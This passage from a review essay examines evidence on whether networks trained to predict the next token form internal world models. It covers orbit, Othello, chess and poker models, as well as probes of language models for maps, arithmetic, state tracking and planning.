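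All five formulas describe predictions from one fine-tuned network. If those predictions are poor, the search will fit different errors in each sample. The result is therefore better evidence that the network lacks Newton's law than that it contains five other laws.

A planet's mass had almost no effect on its orbit in this simulation, so the network could not have learned the mass from positions alone. However, the fine-tuning data included two true force values from each test system, which would help determine the unknown masses. Results were also much the same after training on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

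Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of the task to three language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from a solar system and 10 force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. All three had seen plenty of physics in their training text, so they may have failed to recognise that Newton's law applied.

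### Kepler's ellipses

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the orbit network received its data. The input format divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any other two, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It never learned this accurately enough to compute a force that depends on distance. A linear map from its token representations recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds.

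Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves. Small errors then built up as the networks predicted one position after another, sometimes sending a planet into the sun. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training fixed this. The networks also differed in how many past positions they could see:

| Positions visible | Probe for gravitational force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
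|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. With only two, it has too little history to fit an ellipse well and represents the force instead. The longer history gives better predictions because fitting many points reduces noise.

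A planet's elliptical orbit and its place on that orbit determine where it will go next, just as its position and velocity do. A network can therefore represent the planet's state compactly and accurately, but in a different form from the one researchers are looking for. Vafa and colleagues tested networks on linear functions of position and velocity, which would be hard for a network that represents ellipses to learn from a few examples.

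The reply also has limits. Liu and colleagues used one planet per system and gave the sun the same pull in every case, so the force depended only on the planet's current position. They used linear probes but did not check whether the networks relied on the information the probes recovered. They also did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so it is unknown whether their two-position network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

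### Forcing illegal moves in chess

The tests so far sample histories at random or add detours by a fixed procedure. Balogh and Jelasity instead searched for histories on which a chess network fails. Their strongest opponent chooses the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

This opponent forced an illegal move in 97.2% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, compared with 67.3% for the random opponent. It succeeded in more than 99% of games against networks trained on fewer random games. The network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in only 38–39% of games, but this rose to 86.4% when the test began after 60 random moves. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

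Balogh and Jelasity also tried training the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves, which gives much more direct information about the rules than a single recorded move does. But the random opponent's success rate rose from 67.3% to 87.4% against the network trained on 10 million random games, and from 10.7% to 91.4% against the one trained on 16 million human games. Many of these networks failed once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, so what they learned probably depended on the move number. Balogh and Jelasity still describe this training method as beneficial, but the overall success rates don't support that.

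In another version, they trained the network both to predict moves and to make the board readable by a linear probe. This hardly changed its resistance to attack.

### Why probes and behavioural tests disagree

Probes and behavioural tests disagree partly because they are scored differently. Probe accuracy is usually an average over squares, while a behavioural test may depend on all of them. If errors were independent, a probe that read 99.6% of squares correctly would get the whole board right only 77% of the time. A pair of histories fails the compression test if any one of 30 continuations gives a mismatch, so if mismatches occurred at random in just 2.3% of continuations, half of all pairs would fail. However, Vafa and colleagues found that the number of continuations made little difference to their scores, so the pairs that failed probably had mismatches in much more than 2.3% of continuations.

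A network can also represent the board accurately but fail to use that representation when choosing a move. Balogh and Jelasity tried an opponent that chose moves to confuse the probe that reads the board from the network's activations. When this opponent forced an illegal move from the network trained on 10 million random games, the move was also illegal on the probe's board 85.6% of the time. They also found that the changes to the activations that would improve the probe's reading were almost unrelated to those that would improve the next move.

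Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board representation has little causal role in most of their chess networks. But they read the board from the last layer. In Othello-GPT, editing the board representation in earlier layers changes the predicted moves, but editing it in the last two layers has no effect. The chess networks may likewise use the board in earlier layers and keep an unused copy at the end. Balogh and Jelasity's result would be more convincing if they had edited the board representation in the middle layers and found no effect.

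Checkers is another case in which probes could read the board from a network that played badly. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained networks to predict game records one character at a time. The network trained on 16 million random games produced very few valid games, yet linear probes read the board from it about as well as from one trained on human games. The validity measure was strict, since one wrong character anywhere made a whole game invalid. Joshi and colleagues did not test whether either network used the board.

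Yuan and Søgaard present their work on seven language models as stronger evidence for an Othello world model than the earlier probes provided. Their main measure compares the models with each other rather than with the true board. They took the final activations of two models on the same games, found a linear map from one set to the other, and measured how similar they were after mapping. They did this both with and without telling the algorithm which activations belonged to the same move. The similarity ranged from 69% to 97%.

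Two models can have very similar representations even if neither represents the board accurately. The models in this comparison had learned from only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games chose illegal moves 27–38% of the time. BART and Mistral reached the highest similarity, 97.2%, although about a third of their moves were illegal. Their representations may have matched because both contained simpler information, such as the move number and which squares were occupied. Yuan and Søgaard also give examples in which the square represented most similarly to the predicted move was next to it on the board. These examples are more direct evidence that the models learn something about the board's layout.

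In their tests, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time after training on all the random games. The error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

### Which data and architectures help

Random data brought networks closer to the rules in Othello and Manhattan, but human games worked better in checkers and, by most measures, in chess. The amount of data may explain the difference. When trained on 20,000 games and tested on games of the same kind, all seven of Yuan and Søgaard's models made fewer illegal moves with championship games than with random ones. Random games are more varied, so a network needs to train on many more of them. GPT-2's error rate on random games fell from 26.8% with 20,000 games to 10.4% with 2 million and below 0.1% with the full set of more than 20 million. Chess has more complicated rules than Othello,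 so 10 million random games may have been too few.

Pretraining on text did not help LLaMA-2 avoid illegal moves. With 200,000 random games, the pretrained model made illegal moves 33.4% of the time, compared with 16.9% for the model without pretraining. The difference disappeared with the full dataset.

Architecture also matters. In one of their simplest tests, Vafa and colleagues had networks follow a marker that moved left or right along a line of five positions. The transformer scored 0.483 for respecting state and 0.677 for distinguishing it, while an LSTM scored 0.782 and 0.921. An LSTM is a recurrent network, so it updates a summary of its input at every step, which is close to what tracking a state requires.

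*Chess-World-Model* compares architectures on a harder version of this task. The benchmark uses 10 million human games, and after every move the network must output the complete state: the contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling and en passant rights, and the move counters. An answer counts only if every part is correct. Because the networks are trained on the true state after each move, the benchmark measures how well an architecture can learn to track the board with direct supervision, not whether it would learn to do so by predicting moves.

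With about 8 million parameters, three recurrent architectures were nearly perfect on human games, while a transformer of similar size was clearly worse. With 35–43 million parameters, all four got at least 99.95% of states in human games exactly right. On random games cut to the same lengths as human ones, their scores ranged from 96.6% to 99.0%. Recurrent networks that updated their summary more flexibly generally did better on random games, although some of these comparisons were between networks of different sizes.

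Full-length random games, which last longer than human ones, were much harder, and the best network got about 80% of states right. The accuracy of one recurrent network, Gated DeltaNet, fell from 98.7% on the shortened games to 61.2% on the full ones. An exact rule for updating the board would work equally well at any length, so even networks trained directly on the true state had learned a method that lost accuracy in longer games.

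## What has been found in models trained on human text?

Researchers can look inside a language model for the state of one small subject that text covers, such as geography or addition. If the capacity argument is right, they should find accurate models of some subjects and loose rules for many others.

### Maps of places and dates

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, the names of places and historical figures and trained linear probes on the activations. For names they had not been trained on, the probes predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, and the year of a person's death with an R² of 0.79 to 0.84. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn "literal world models" and not merely superficial statistics.

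The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the numbers but rejected the conclusion, because word counts alone give a rough idea of where cities are. Dallas and Austin, for example, often appear together in sentences about Texas. Researchers had already shown this with much simpler methods in 2009 and 2017. Marcus's co-author Ernest Davis objected that the published map put a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. If the language model used this map, it would also get the distances from those cities wrong, and Davis was willing to bet that it doesn't. In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's terms, he doubted that the map was causal.

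Davis also complained that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that the two ends meet. This may be a limit of the probe, because a single weighted sum can only produce a position on a line.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested Marcus's point on Gurnee and Tegmark's own data. He used static word vectors, which are lists of 300 numbers that summarise which other words tend to appear near a given word. A word's vector is the same in every sentence, and Barenholtz simply averaged the vectors of the words in each name. He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, so that two towns with the same name had different vectors. The table compares them with two language models on the same places and people:

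| Source of the numbers | Latitude / longitude (R²) | Median error for places | Year of death (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Fixed word associations come close to the language models in R². However, the article vectors have an advantage in this comparison because they start with the right person or place already identified and come from Wikipedia, the source of the test data. The language models also compare better on median error. Pythia and the article vectors have almost the same R² for places, but Pythia's median error is half as large.

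A high R² is easy to reach here because most of the variation lies between countries. Guessing the average location of the places in each place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true values was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Barenholtz also trained probes with one continent left out at a time, and every probe did worse on the missing continent than a constant guess. The probes should have worked there if the activations had one consistent direction for "north".

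### Why word counts contain a map

A theory by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explains where these maps come from. Take the months of the year. Writers mention December alongside January more often than alongside July, and to a good approximation only the gap between two months matters. The probability that words i and j appear near each other is then

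P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance between i and j)

where P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the two words, and C typically gets smaller as the distance grows. Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors learned from such statistics are made up of waves. For month number x, the two largest components are proportional to cos(2πx/12) and sin(2πx/12), which places the twelve months on a circle. Smaller components repeat two or more times a year. Historical years don't repeat, so they form an open curve, and places form a curved sheet. A linear probe can recover a date or a location by adding up enough waves.

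The researchers found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. The months still formed a circle when the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", vary with the season, and their co-occurrences with the months were enough to restore the order.

This theory supports Marcus's claim that simple statistics can produce a map. But the statistics have this form because a real variable, such as the time of year, affects many words at once, and a network that learns these statistics recovers that variable. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore present a false choice between superficial statistics and a model of the world, at least for maps and calendars.

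### Do models use their maps?

In several experiments, researchers have tried to answer Davis's objection by changing the activations. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses one from 2023, in which Chen and colleagues pushed the activations for a place such as Tokyo towards or away from the values that a probe associated with its true coordinates. Pushing them towards those values barely improved the model's answers. They suggested that the model was already close to the best it could do. The 2025 paper objects to scoring the answers against geographical fact, and argues that a network trained only to predict text should be judged by how probable each answer is in text.

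Other researchers have studied the positions of objects in a described scene, which a model cannot have memorised the way it might have memorised the location of Tokyo. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained probes to read these positions and report, after interventions, that models use them. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports weaker results, with probes reaching an R² of at most 0.37 to 0.40. Replacing activations in the middle layers shifted the model's answers towards a different layout, but the paper describes the spatial information as fragmented and only weakly connected to the model's decisions.

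Models can do poorly on spatial questions even when the prompt contains every relevant number. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) supplied coordinates, distances and compass bearings and asked multiple-choice questions about them, on which guessing would give 33% accuracy. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the strongest result, answering 66.7% of the distance questions correctly but scoring only 44.7% for consistency.

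These experiments show that spatial information affects some answers. Davis's more demanding test would take a city that is misplaced on the model's internal map and check whether the distances the model states contain the same error.

### Addition

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics rather than a compact procedure. Addition is a good candidate for a compact procedure because it has a short exact rule and comes up in many kinds of text. The team studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in which every number was a single token.

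They first looked for the components of each network that affect its answer. They ran a prompt, replaced one component's activations with those from a different prompt, and measured how much the answer changed. This gave them a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the network's performance. When they kept the circuit and fixed everything else at its average activation, the network retained 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In the middle and later layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

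Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one simple pattern. One neuron fired on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and others fired when the first number was even. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of answers that fit its pattern, and for 226 − 68 many of these small increases together made 158 the highest-scoring answer. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit that pattern by an average of 29%, from a starting accuracy of 95%. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

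The 96% figure describes the circuit and would hold whatever method the circuit used. The evidence for heuristics comes from the pattern matching, in which the researchers chose the categories and counted a 60% overlap as a match. They expected to find fewer relevant heuristics on problems the model got wrong but found more, although the neurons gave less total support to the correct answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion from two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a newer version of Llama. They found that the networks represent a number a as a generalised helix, built from

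a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term is a straight line, and each value of T adds a circle that the numbers go round once every T steps. The network adds two numbers by combining their positions on each circle, much as one adds hours on a clock. In 36 + 59, for example, 36 is six-tenths of the way round the circle with a period of 10, and 59 is nine-tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, ending halfway round, so the sum must end in 5. The circle with a period of 100 and the straight line indicate the sum's approximate size.

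Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing a number's activations in GPT-J with the nine-term helix. At the best layer, this had 86% of the effect of restoring the real activations, compared with 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms. GPT-J could still solve 80% of the problems using only 1% of its neurons. Modelling those neurons' inputs as waves gave about three-quarters of the performance of the real inputs. They could not find the step that turns the two helices into the helix for the sum. The helix also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, and on three of five other numerical tasks it explained less than a generic summary of the same size.

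### Heuristics or an algorithm?

The algorithmic and heuristic accounts of arithmetic are closer than *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) suggests when it describes researchers as divided into two camps. A neuron that follows a wave with a period of 2 will respond to even numbers, one with a period of 10 will respond to a particular last digit, and one with a slower wave will favour a range of results. Nikankin and colleagues would classify all of these as heuristics, so the two camps may have been describing some of the same neurons in different terms. Nikankin and colleagues accept that wave-like features contribute, but consider them only one part of a more complicated mechanism.

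Partial rules of this kind can also combine to give an exact answer. If one part of a network computes that a sum ends in 5 and another computes that it lies between 91 and 99, the answer must be 95. This resembles the parallel adding circuit that a commenter compared with Othello-GPT. The models' accuracy shows that they don't always combine the parts correctly. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

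In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) summarises it as one pathway for the rough size of the result and another for its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first pathway estimates a sum of about 92. The second contains what amounts to an addition-table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. The same entry was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that one sub-model can serve many kinds of text.

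*Modular Arithmetic* reports that separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits, and presents this as evidence of a structured process. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that answers questions about months by ordinary addition. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 6 and 8 on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 to get 14, which corresponds to February. Goodfire supports this by steering the activations along all the circles at once. The circle of twelve months that Karkada and colleagues describe seems to offer a more direct method, so a network can contain a neat representation and still use another for a given task.

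Other results suggest that the structure has limits. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that a previously identified arithmetic circuit worked on simple prompts but failed on word problems and code. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the mechanism as still debated. It proposes that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it, a process that noise can disturb.

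### Keeping track of what changes

Stories, recipes and computer programs describe things that change, so a reader has to keep track of their current state. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks state-tracking tasks by how the updates interact. In the easiest tasks, facts don't change once stated, as with a character's place of birth. At the next level, each update replaces an old value, as in "Maria moved the key to her coat", so only the latest update matters. The harder tasks include updates that depend on the current state. To apply "swap the two cups", a reader must already know what is under each cup.

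Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a task of this harder kind. Earlier work had shown that language models encode changing facts about the things a text describes, but not how they compute those facts. The researchers trained or fine-tuned models to read a series of shuffles of a few objects and give the objects' order after each shuffle. With five or more objects, many other state-tracking problems can be converted into this task, including following any finite automaton.

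A person would apply the shuffles one at a time. A transformer that did this would need a new layer for every shuffle. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of this method. Their models consistently learned one of two others:

- **The associative method.** Two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle, so the network can combine neighbouring shuffles before it knows the order of the objects. The first layer combines pairs, the next combines those into groups of four, and so on. After layer l, the activations at each step hold the combined effect of the last 2ˡ shuffles, so six layers are enough for 64 shuffles.
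- **The parity-associative method.** Any shuffle is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps. The network first works out whether the total is even or odd, which takes only a few layers however long the series is. For five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders. The network then finds the right one by combining shuffles in groups.

Probes give different results for the two methods. In the associative method, the share of final orders that a probe can read roughly doubles with each layer. In the other method, a probe can read whether the number of swaps is even or odd much earlier. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, although the researchers could influence it by first training the model on a related task. The second method was harder for models to implement reliably, and which method a model had learned sometimes made a large difference on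 long series.

These models therefore learned a compact procedure, sometimes combined with a shortcut. In Othello, by contrast, the joint effect of two moves depends on the whole board, which may be one reason why Othello-GPT relies on so many local rules. The shuffle models' training was also unusually helpful, since it supplied the correct order after every shuffle, whereas ordinary text rarely reports the full state of anything. Li, Guo and Andreas suggest that language models may use the same mechanisms when they read stories or code, but their experiments don't establish this.

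### Planning with blocks and parcels

Text-trained models can also learn a closed rule system through fine-tuning. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained Google's Gemma-2-9B to write plans in two simple worlds. In Blocksworld, a robot arm stacks blocks on a table. In Logistics, an aeroplane carries packages between cities. Each training example included a goal, a starting state and a list of valid actions, but not the states in between. A much smaller network trained from scratch on the same plans performed poorly, so Gemma's earlier training on text and code, or its larger size, seems to have helped.

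The researchers compared random sequences of actions, random sequences that never returned to an earlier state, and efficient plans from a conventional planning program. They then tested whether the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. They also tried larger Blocksworld problems than any in the training data, which had three to five blocks:

| Training plans (Blocksworld) | Valid plans, 3–5 blocks | All valid actions ranked first | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 10 blocks |
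|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, no repeated states | 99% | 36% | 53% | 0% |
| Efficient | 100% | 9% | 59% | 6% |

All three models wrote almost perfect plans for problems of familiar size, and linear probes could tell valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly in each. The very low ranking score for efficient plans therefore does not mean that the model couldn't recognise valid actions. Like a network trained on strong chess games, it probably gave unhelpful actions a low probability whether or not they were valid.

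In models trained on random plans, probes could always detect whether the arm was empty but often failed to detect which block was on top of which. Emami and colleagues call this partial recovery of the world model. They note that some facts are harder for a probe to learn because they are rarely true, so some of these failures may come from the probes rather than the models.

The rules of Blocksworld are the same for ten blocks as for five, but performance fell steeply as Emami and colleagues added blocks. Training on random plans gave the best ranking of valid actions and the worst results on larger problems. The random plans had only two to five steps, so they contained little information about reaching distant goals. The probes for valid actions still worked well on the larger problems, so the models represented something useful that they failed to turn into plans. The researchers did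 not change the representations to see whether the plans depended on them.

### Chess in language models

Chess offers the closest comparison with Othello, because language models see many game records in their training text. The early evidence was discouraging. In 2023, Marcus pointed to illegal moves by the latest GPT models and guessed that ChatGPT could not reliably say how many white bishops were left after 37 moves. In *LLMs aren’t world models* (August 2025), the programmer yosefk described two games in which he deliberately played weak moves that a model would rarely have seen. In the first, played a year or two earlier, the model tried at about move 10 to move a knight that wasn't there. In the second, the model lost track of the board by move 9.

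He argued that knowing where the pieces are would help a model predict chess moves and commentary "very marginally, if at all". This is the capacity argument applied to chess. But he reported only two games, against models he didn't name, and language models have improved greatly since then.

More systematic tests usually give the model the current position. *LLM CHESS* (2025) also supplies a list of legal moves, because many models could not play consistently without one. Removing the list lowered the win-loss score by 30% for a version of Grok 3 mini and by 10% for o4-mini, both on low reasoning settings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested models on 500 impossible positions, with instructions to check each one before evaluating it. Individual models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of them.

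*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) asked models for the best move in a given position. It reports that the answer was not a properly written move 0.07% of the time for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, 0.67% with minimal reasoning, and 14.4% for a version of Claude Opus. The much older GPT-3.5 made this error only 0.20% of the time, so these figures reflect formatting habits more than knowledge of chess.

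None of these three tests requires a model to work out the position from the moves alone, as Othello-GPT had to do. They also mostly cover models from 2025, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models are harder to test because a model that reasons in writing can note down the board after every move, so a perfect game would not show that its activations contain the board. A test closer to the Othello experiments would use unfamiliar games, give the model only the moves and allow no written reasoning.

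### Local models and a global one

The clearest compact structures in language models concern small, regular subjects. Models represent months as a circle and numbers as a helix, and they combine shuffles in pairs. Each subject has a simple pattern that covers every case, and a network can learn it from fine-tuning or from text that mentions the subject often. Geography is less regular, since no formula gives the location of a town, and the models' maps show the right country much more reliably than the right place within it. Blocksworld has simple rules, but the fine-tuned planners learned methods that failed on larger problems.

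The capacity argument predicts roughly this mixture, although this doesn't show that capacity is the cause. Researchers chose these subjects partly because they are easy to study, so the results don't show how much of a language model's behaviour depends on compact structure and how much on loose rules.

These are at most local world models, and some lack the evidence of causal use needed to count even as that. A global model would also have to connect its parts. For example, if an intervention moved a city on the internal map, the language model's answers about the city's climate, time zone and travel times should all change to match. The addition component that also predicts publication years shows that a model can use the same component for different subjects, but no experiment described here tests whether a language model's separate representations of the world are connected in this way.

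## How far can findings about game models be carried over to language models?

People use the Othello results to support three different conclusions about language models:

- **Existence.** Training a network to predict the next token can produce a representation of a hidden state that the network then uses.
- **Typicality.** Language models generally form such representations of the world that their training text describes.
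- **A fortiori** (Latin for "all the more so"). If a network learns heuristics even for a game as simple as Othello, a language model must rely on them even more.

### From one network to many

One good example is enough to show that next-token prediction can teach a network more than surface statistics, and Othello-GPT is such an example. The network learned from move lists alone, and editing its internal representation of the board changes its predictions to match. This conclusion does not depend on Othello resembling ordinary text.

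*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses an example from a language model, a pattern of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appears when the model processes text about the bridge in different languages or a picture of it. When researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The model therefore uses the representation, although recognising a bridge is simpler than keeping track of a changing board.

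Showing that the Othello result is typical is much harder, because it would take a representative sample of the subjects people write about. Researchers chose Othello because its state is easy to list, so we can't infer from it how often networks learn the state of other subjects. The result isn't even typical of Othello networks. Probes read the board much less accurately in the network trained on championship games, and a few random moves were enough to make that network play illegal ones.

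Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that the same language model can repeat memorised passages, rely on counts of short word sequences, and form abstract concepts. They therefore think it is a mistake to ask how well language models in general understand the world, and would ask instead which of these mechanisms performs a given task in a given model. On this approach, findings about Othello-GPT suggest what to look for when a language model plays chess or follows a recipe, but researchers still have to examine that model on that task.

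### Does Othello show that text must be worse?

The a fortiori inference treats Othello as the easiest case, so if a network fails to learn a coherent model there, a language model is even less likely to learn one. Quanta Magazine comes close to making this inference when it goes from findings about Othello and Manhattan to the view that today's models learn disconnected rules of thumb. It compares researchers to the blind men in the parable who each touch one part of an elephant, because they look for a coherent Othello board and find only fragments.

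Othello-GPT computes the board state with many local rules, and a linear probe can read that state from the network almost perfectly. Even if this finding carried over to language models, it would show only that they compute their representations with many local rules, not that they lack representations of the world.

There is also evidence against the inference itself. Language models trained to keep track of a series of shuffles learned a compact method, so a network trained on text need not use more heuristics than Othello-GPT on every task. The inference holds only if Othello favours compact procedures at least as much as text does in every way that matters, and in some ways it may not.

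The table below lists the main differences. "Overstate" means that anyone who expects language models to resemble Othello-GPT will expect them to have more world models, or more accurate ones, than they do.

| Difference | Othello experiments | Human text | Effect on game results as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The same short rules apply to every position | Many facts are of little help with new cases | Overstate |
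| Full determinism | The moves settle the whole board | A passage leaves most of the situation uncertain | Overstate |
| One task | The network only predicts legal moves | One network covers thousands of subjects | Could go either way |
| Spare capacity | The network has more weights than it needs | The network has too few weights for everything useful | Could go either way |
| Random-play data | Unusual positions are common, and almost any disc can matter | Writers mostly describe familiar situations | Overstate |
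| Answer key | Researchers can calculate the true board | Researchers rarely know the full state | Neither, because it affects what researchers can find and not what the network learns |

Because Othello-GPT has only one task, it can use a large part of its activations to represent the board, but that representation is useful only for that task. A language model benefits more from a representation it can use in many contexts.

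*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) studies networks in a small artificial setting where the "world" is the coordinates of 5,075 cities. The networks learned from text generated by up to seven geometric tasks about those cities. Networks trained on different single tasks arranged the cities differently in their internal representations, but networks trained on several tasks arranged them more similarly, even when they had no task in common. This suggests that networks trained on one task may give too pessimistic a picture of networks trained on many.

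However, the same study also found that when the researchers fine-tuned networks to add new cities, some tasks, which they call divergent, prevented the networks from fitting those cities into the existing arrangement. All seven tasks were also about the same coordinates, whereas many subjects in ordinary text have little in common.

Spare capacity is just as ambiguous, because it gives Othello-GPT room for a complete model of the board but also for thousands of special rules. A language model's shortage of capacity could prevent it from modelling rare subjects exactly, as the capacity argument predicts. For common subjects, the same shortage could make it more likely to learn one general rule than a long list of cases.

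A network with enough spare capacity to memorise special cases can still learn a general method. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a network keeps training long after it has memorised its examples and seems to have stopped improving, then suddenly begins to solve new examples as well. Measures of the network's complexity typically fall during this change, as if it had replaced its memorised answers with something simpler. However, nobody has shown that more training would have this effect on Othello-GPT.

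Nanda could tell that "mine" and "yours" were better labels than "black" and "white" because he could score both against the true board. Open-ended text has no equivalent answer key. If a language model represents a situation in an equally unexpected form, researchers may wrongly conclude that the representation is missing because they never tried the right labels.

### Poker, programs and mazes

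If the openness of text makes world models rare or inaccurate, those models should get worse as researchers add uncertainty to a closed rule system. Poker adds hidden cards and chance. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained an 87-million-parameter network on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em, in which players combine two private cards with up to five shared ones. The programs that played these hands estimated their chances of winning by simulation, then bet in randomly chosen styles, some bolder than others. The network learned by filling in missing pieces of the game record, a task similar but not identical to next-token prediction.

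Kamel and colleagues first trained probes to read what kind of hand a player held, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. But the visible cards determine the kind of hand, so identifying it involves no more uncertainty than reading an Othello board. The nonlinear probe was just as accurate in the network's first layer, where it may have compared the cards itself. The data contained too few straights and flushes to test these rarer hands.

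A player's chance of winning is a better test, because it depends on cards that the player can't see. A nonlinear probe's estimates of this chance had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values, so they explained about 35% of the variation. The estimates were most accurate when the probe used the early layers.

Kamel and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect more than this. Suppose a predictor gives each possible hidden state s a probability b(s) after reading the record h. If the players' way of playing is fixed, the chance of any future event F is

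Pr(F | h) = Σₛ b(s) · v_F(s)

where v_F(s) is the chance of F when the hidden state is s. This is a weighted sum, so if the network stored these probabilities directly, a linear probe could read the chance of winning from them. Because the reported result comes from a nonlinear probe, the network may hold only the ingredients of such an estimate. Kamel and colleagues also report no interventions, so it is unknown whether the network uses this information.

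We would expect the poker result if uncertainty weakens world models, but it has other possible explanations. The players' varied styles make their bets a noisy guide to their cards, so knowing the chance of winning may not have helped the network much. Small networks represented uncertainty very accurately in the hidden Markov experiments of Shai and colleagues, so uncertainty alone need not be an obstacle.

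Computer programs follow exact rules, as games do, but their text does not show the state. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the grids the program turned them into, but never the grids in between.

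A 350-million-parameter network trained on this text learned to write programs for new examples, and 92.4% of its programs were correct. As the network wrote each instruction, Jin and Rinard used probes to read where the robot would be at that point, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. A linear probe scored 63.2% on a combined measure of the three, and the most powerful nonlinear probe scored 82.3%.

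A nonlinear probe might have worked this out from a stored list of instructions. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant. In one version "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings, and in a more drastic one "turn right" meant "move forward". They traced the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes on the same activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones. They did worse:

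| Meaning of the instructions | Linear probe | Most powerful probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| Left and right swapped | 57.3% | 80.6% |
| Drastically changed | 53.1% | 76.1% |

The differences suggest that the network had computed some of the robot's state under the original rules. They are also fairly small, so the probes may have done much of the computation. Jin and Rinard call this test an intervention, but they changed the meaning of the programs rather than the network's activations, so it doesn't show that the network used the robot's state to choose instructions.

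Karel is deterministic and has only a few rules, so open-endedness cannot explain why linear probes recover its state much less accurately than they recover an Othello board. The cause may be the choice of labels, which also lowered probe accuracy in Othello until Nanda changed them, or the network may have needed only part of the robot's state.

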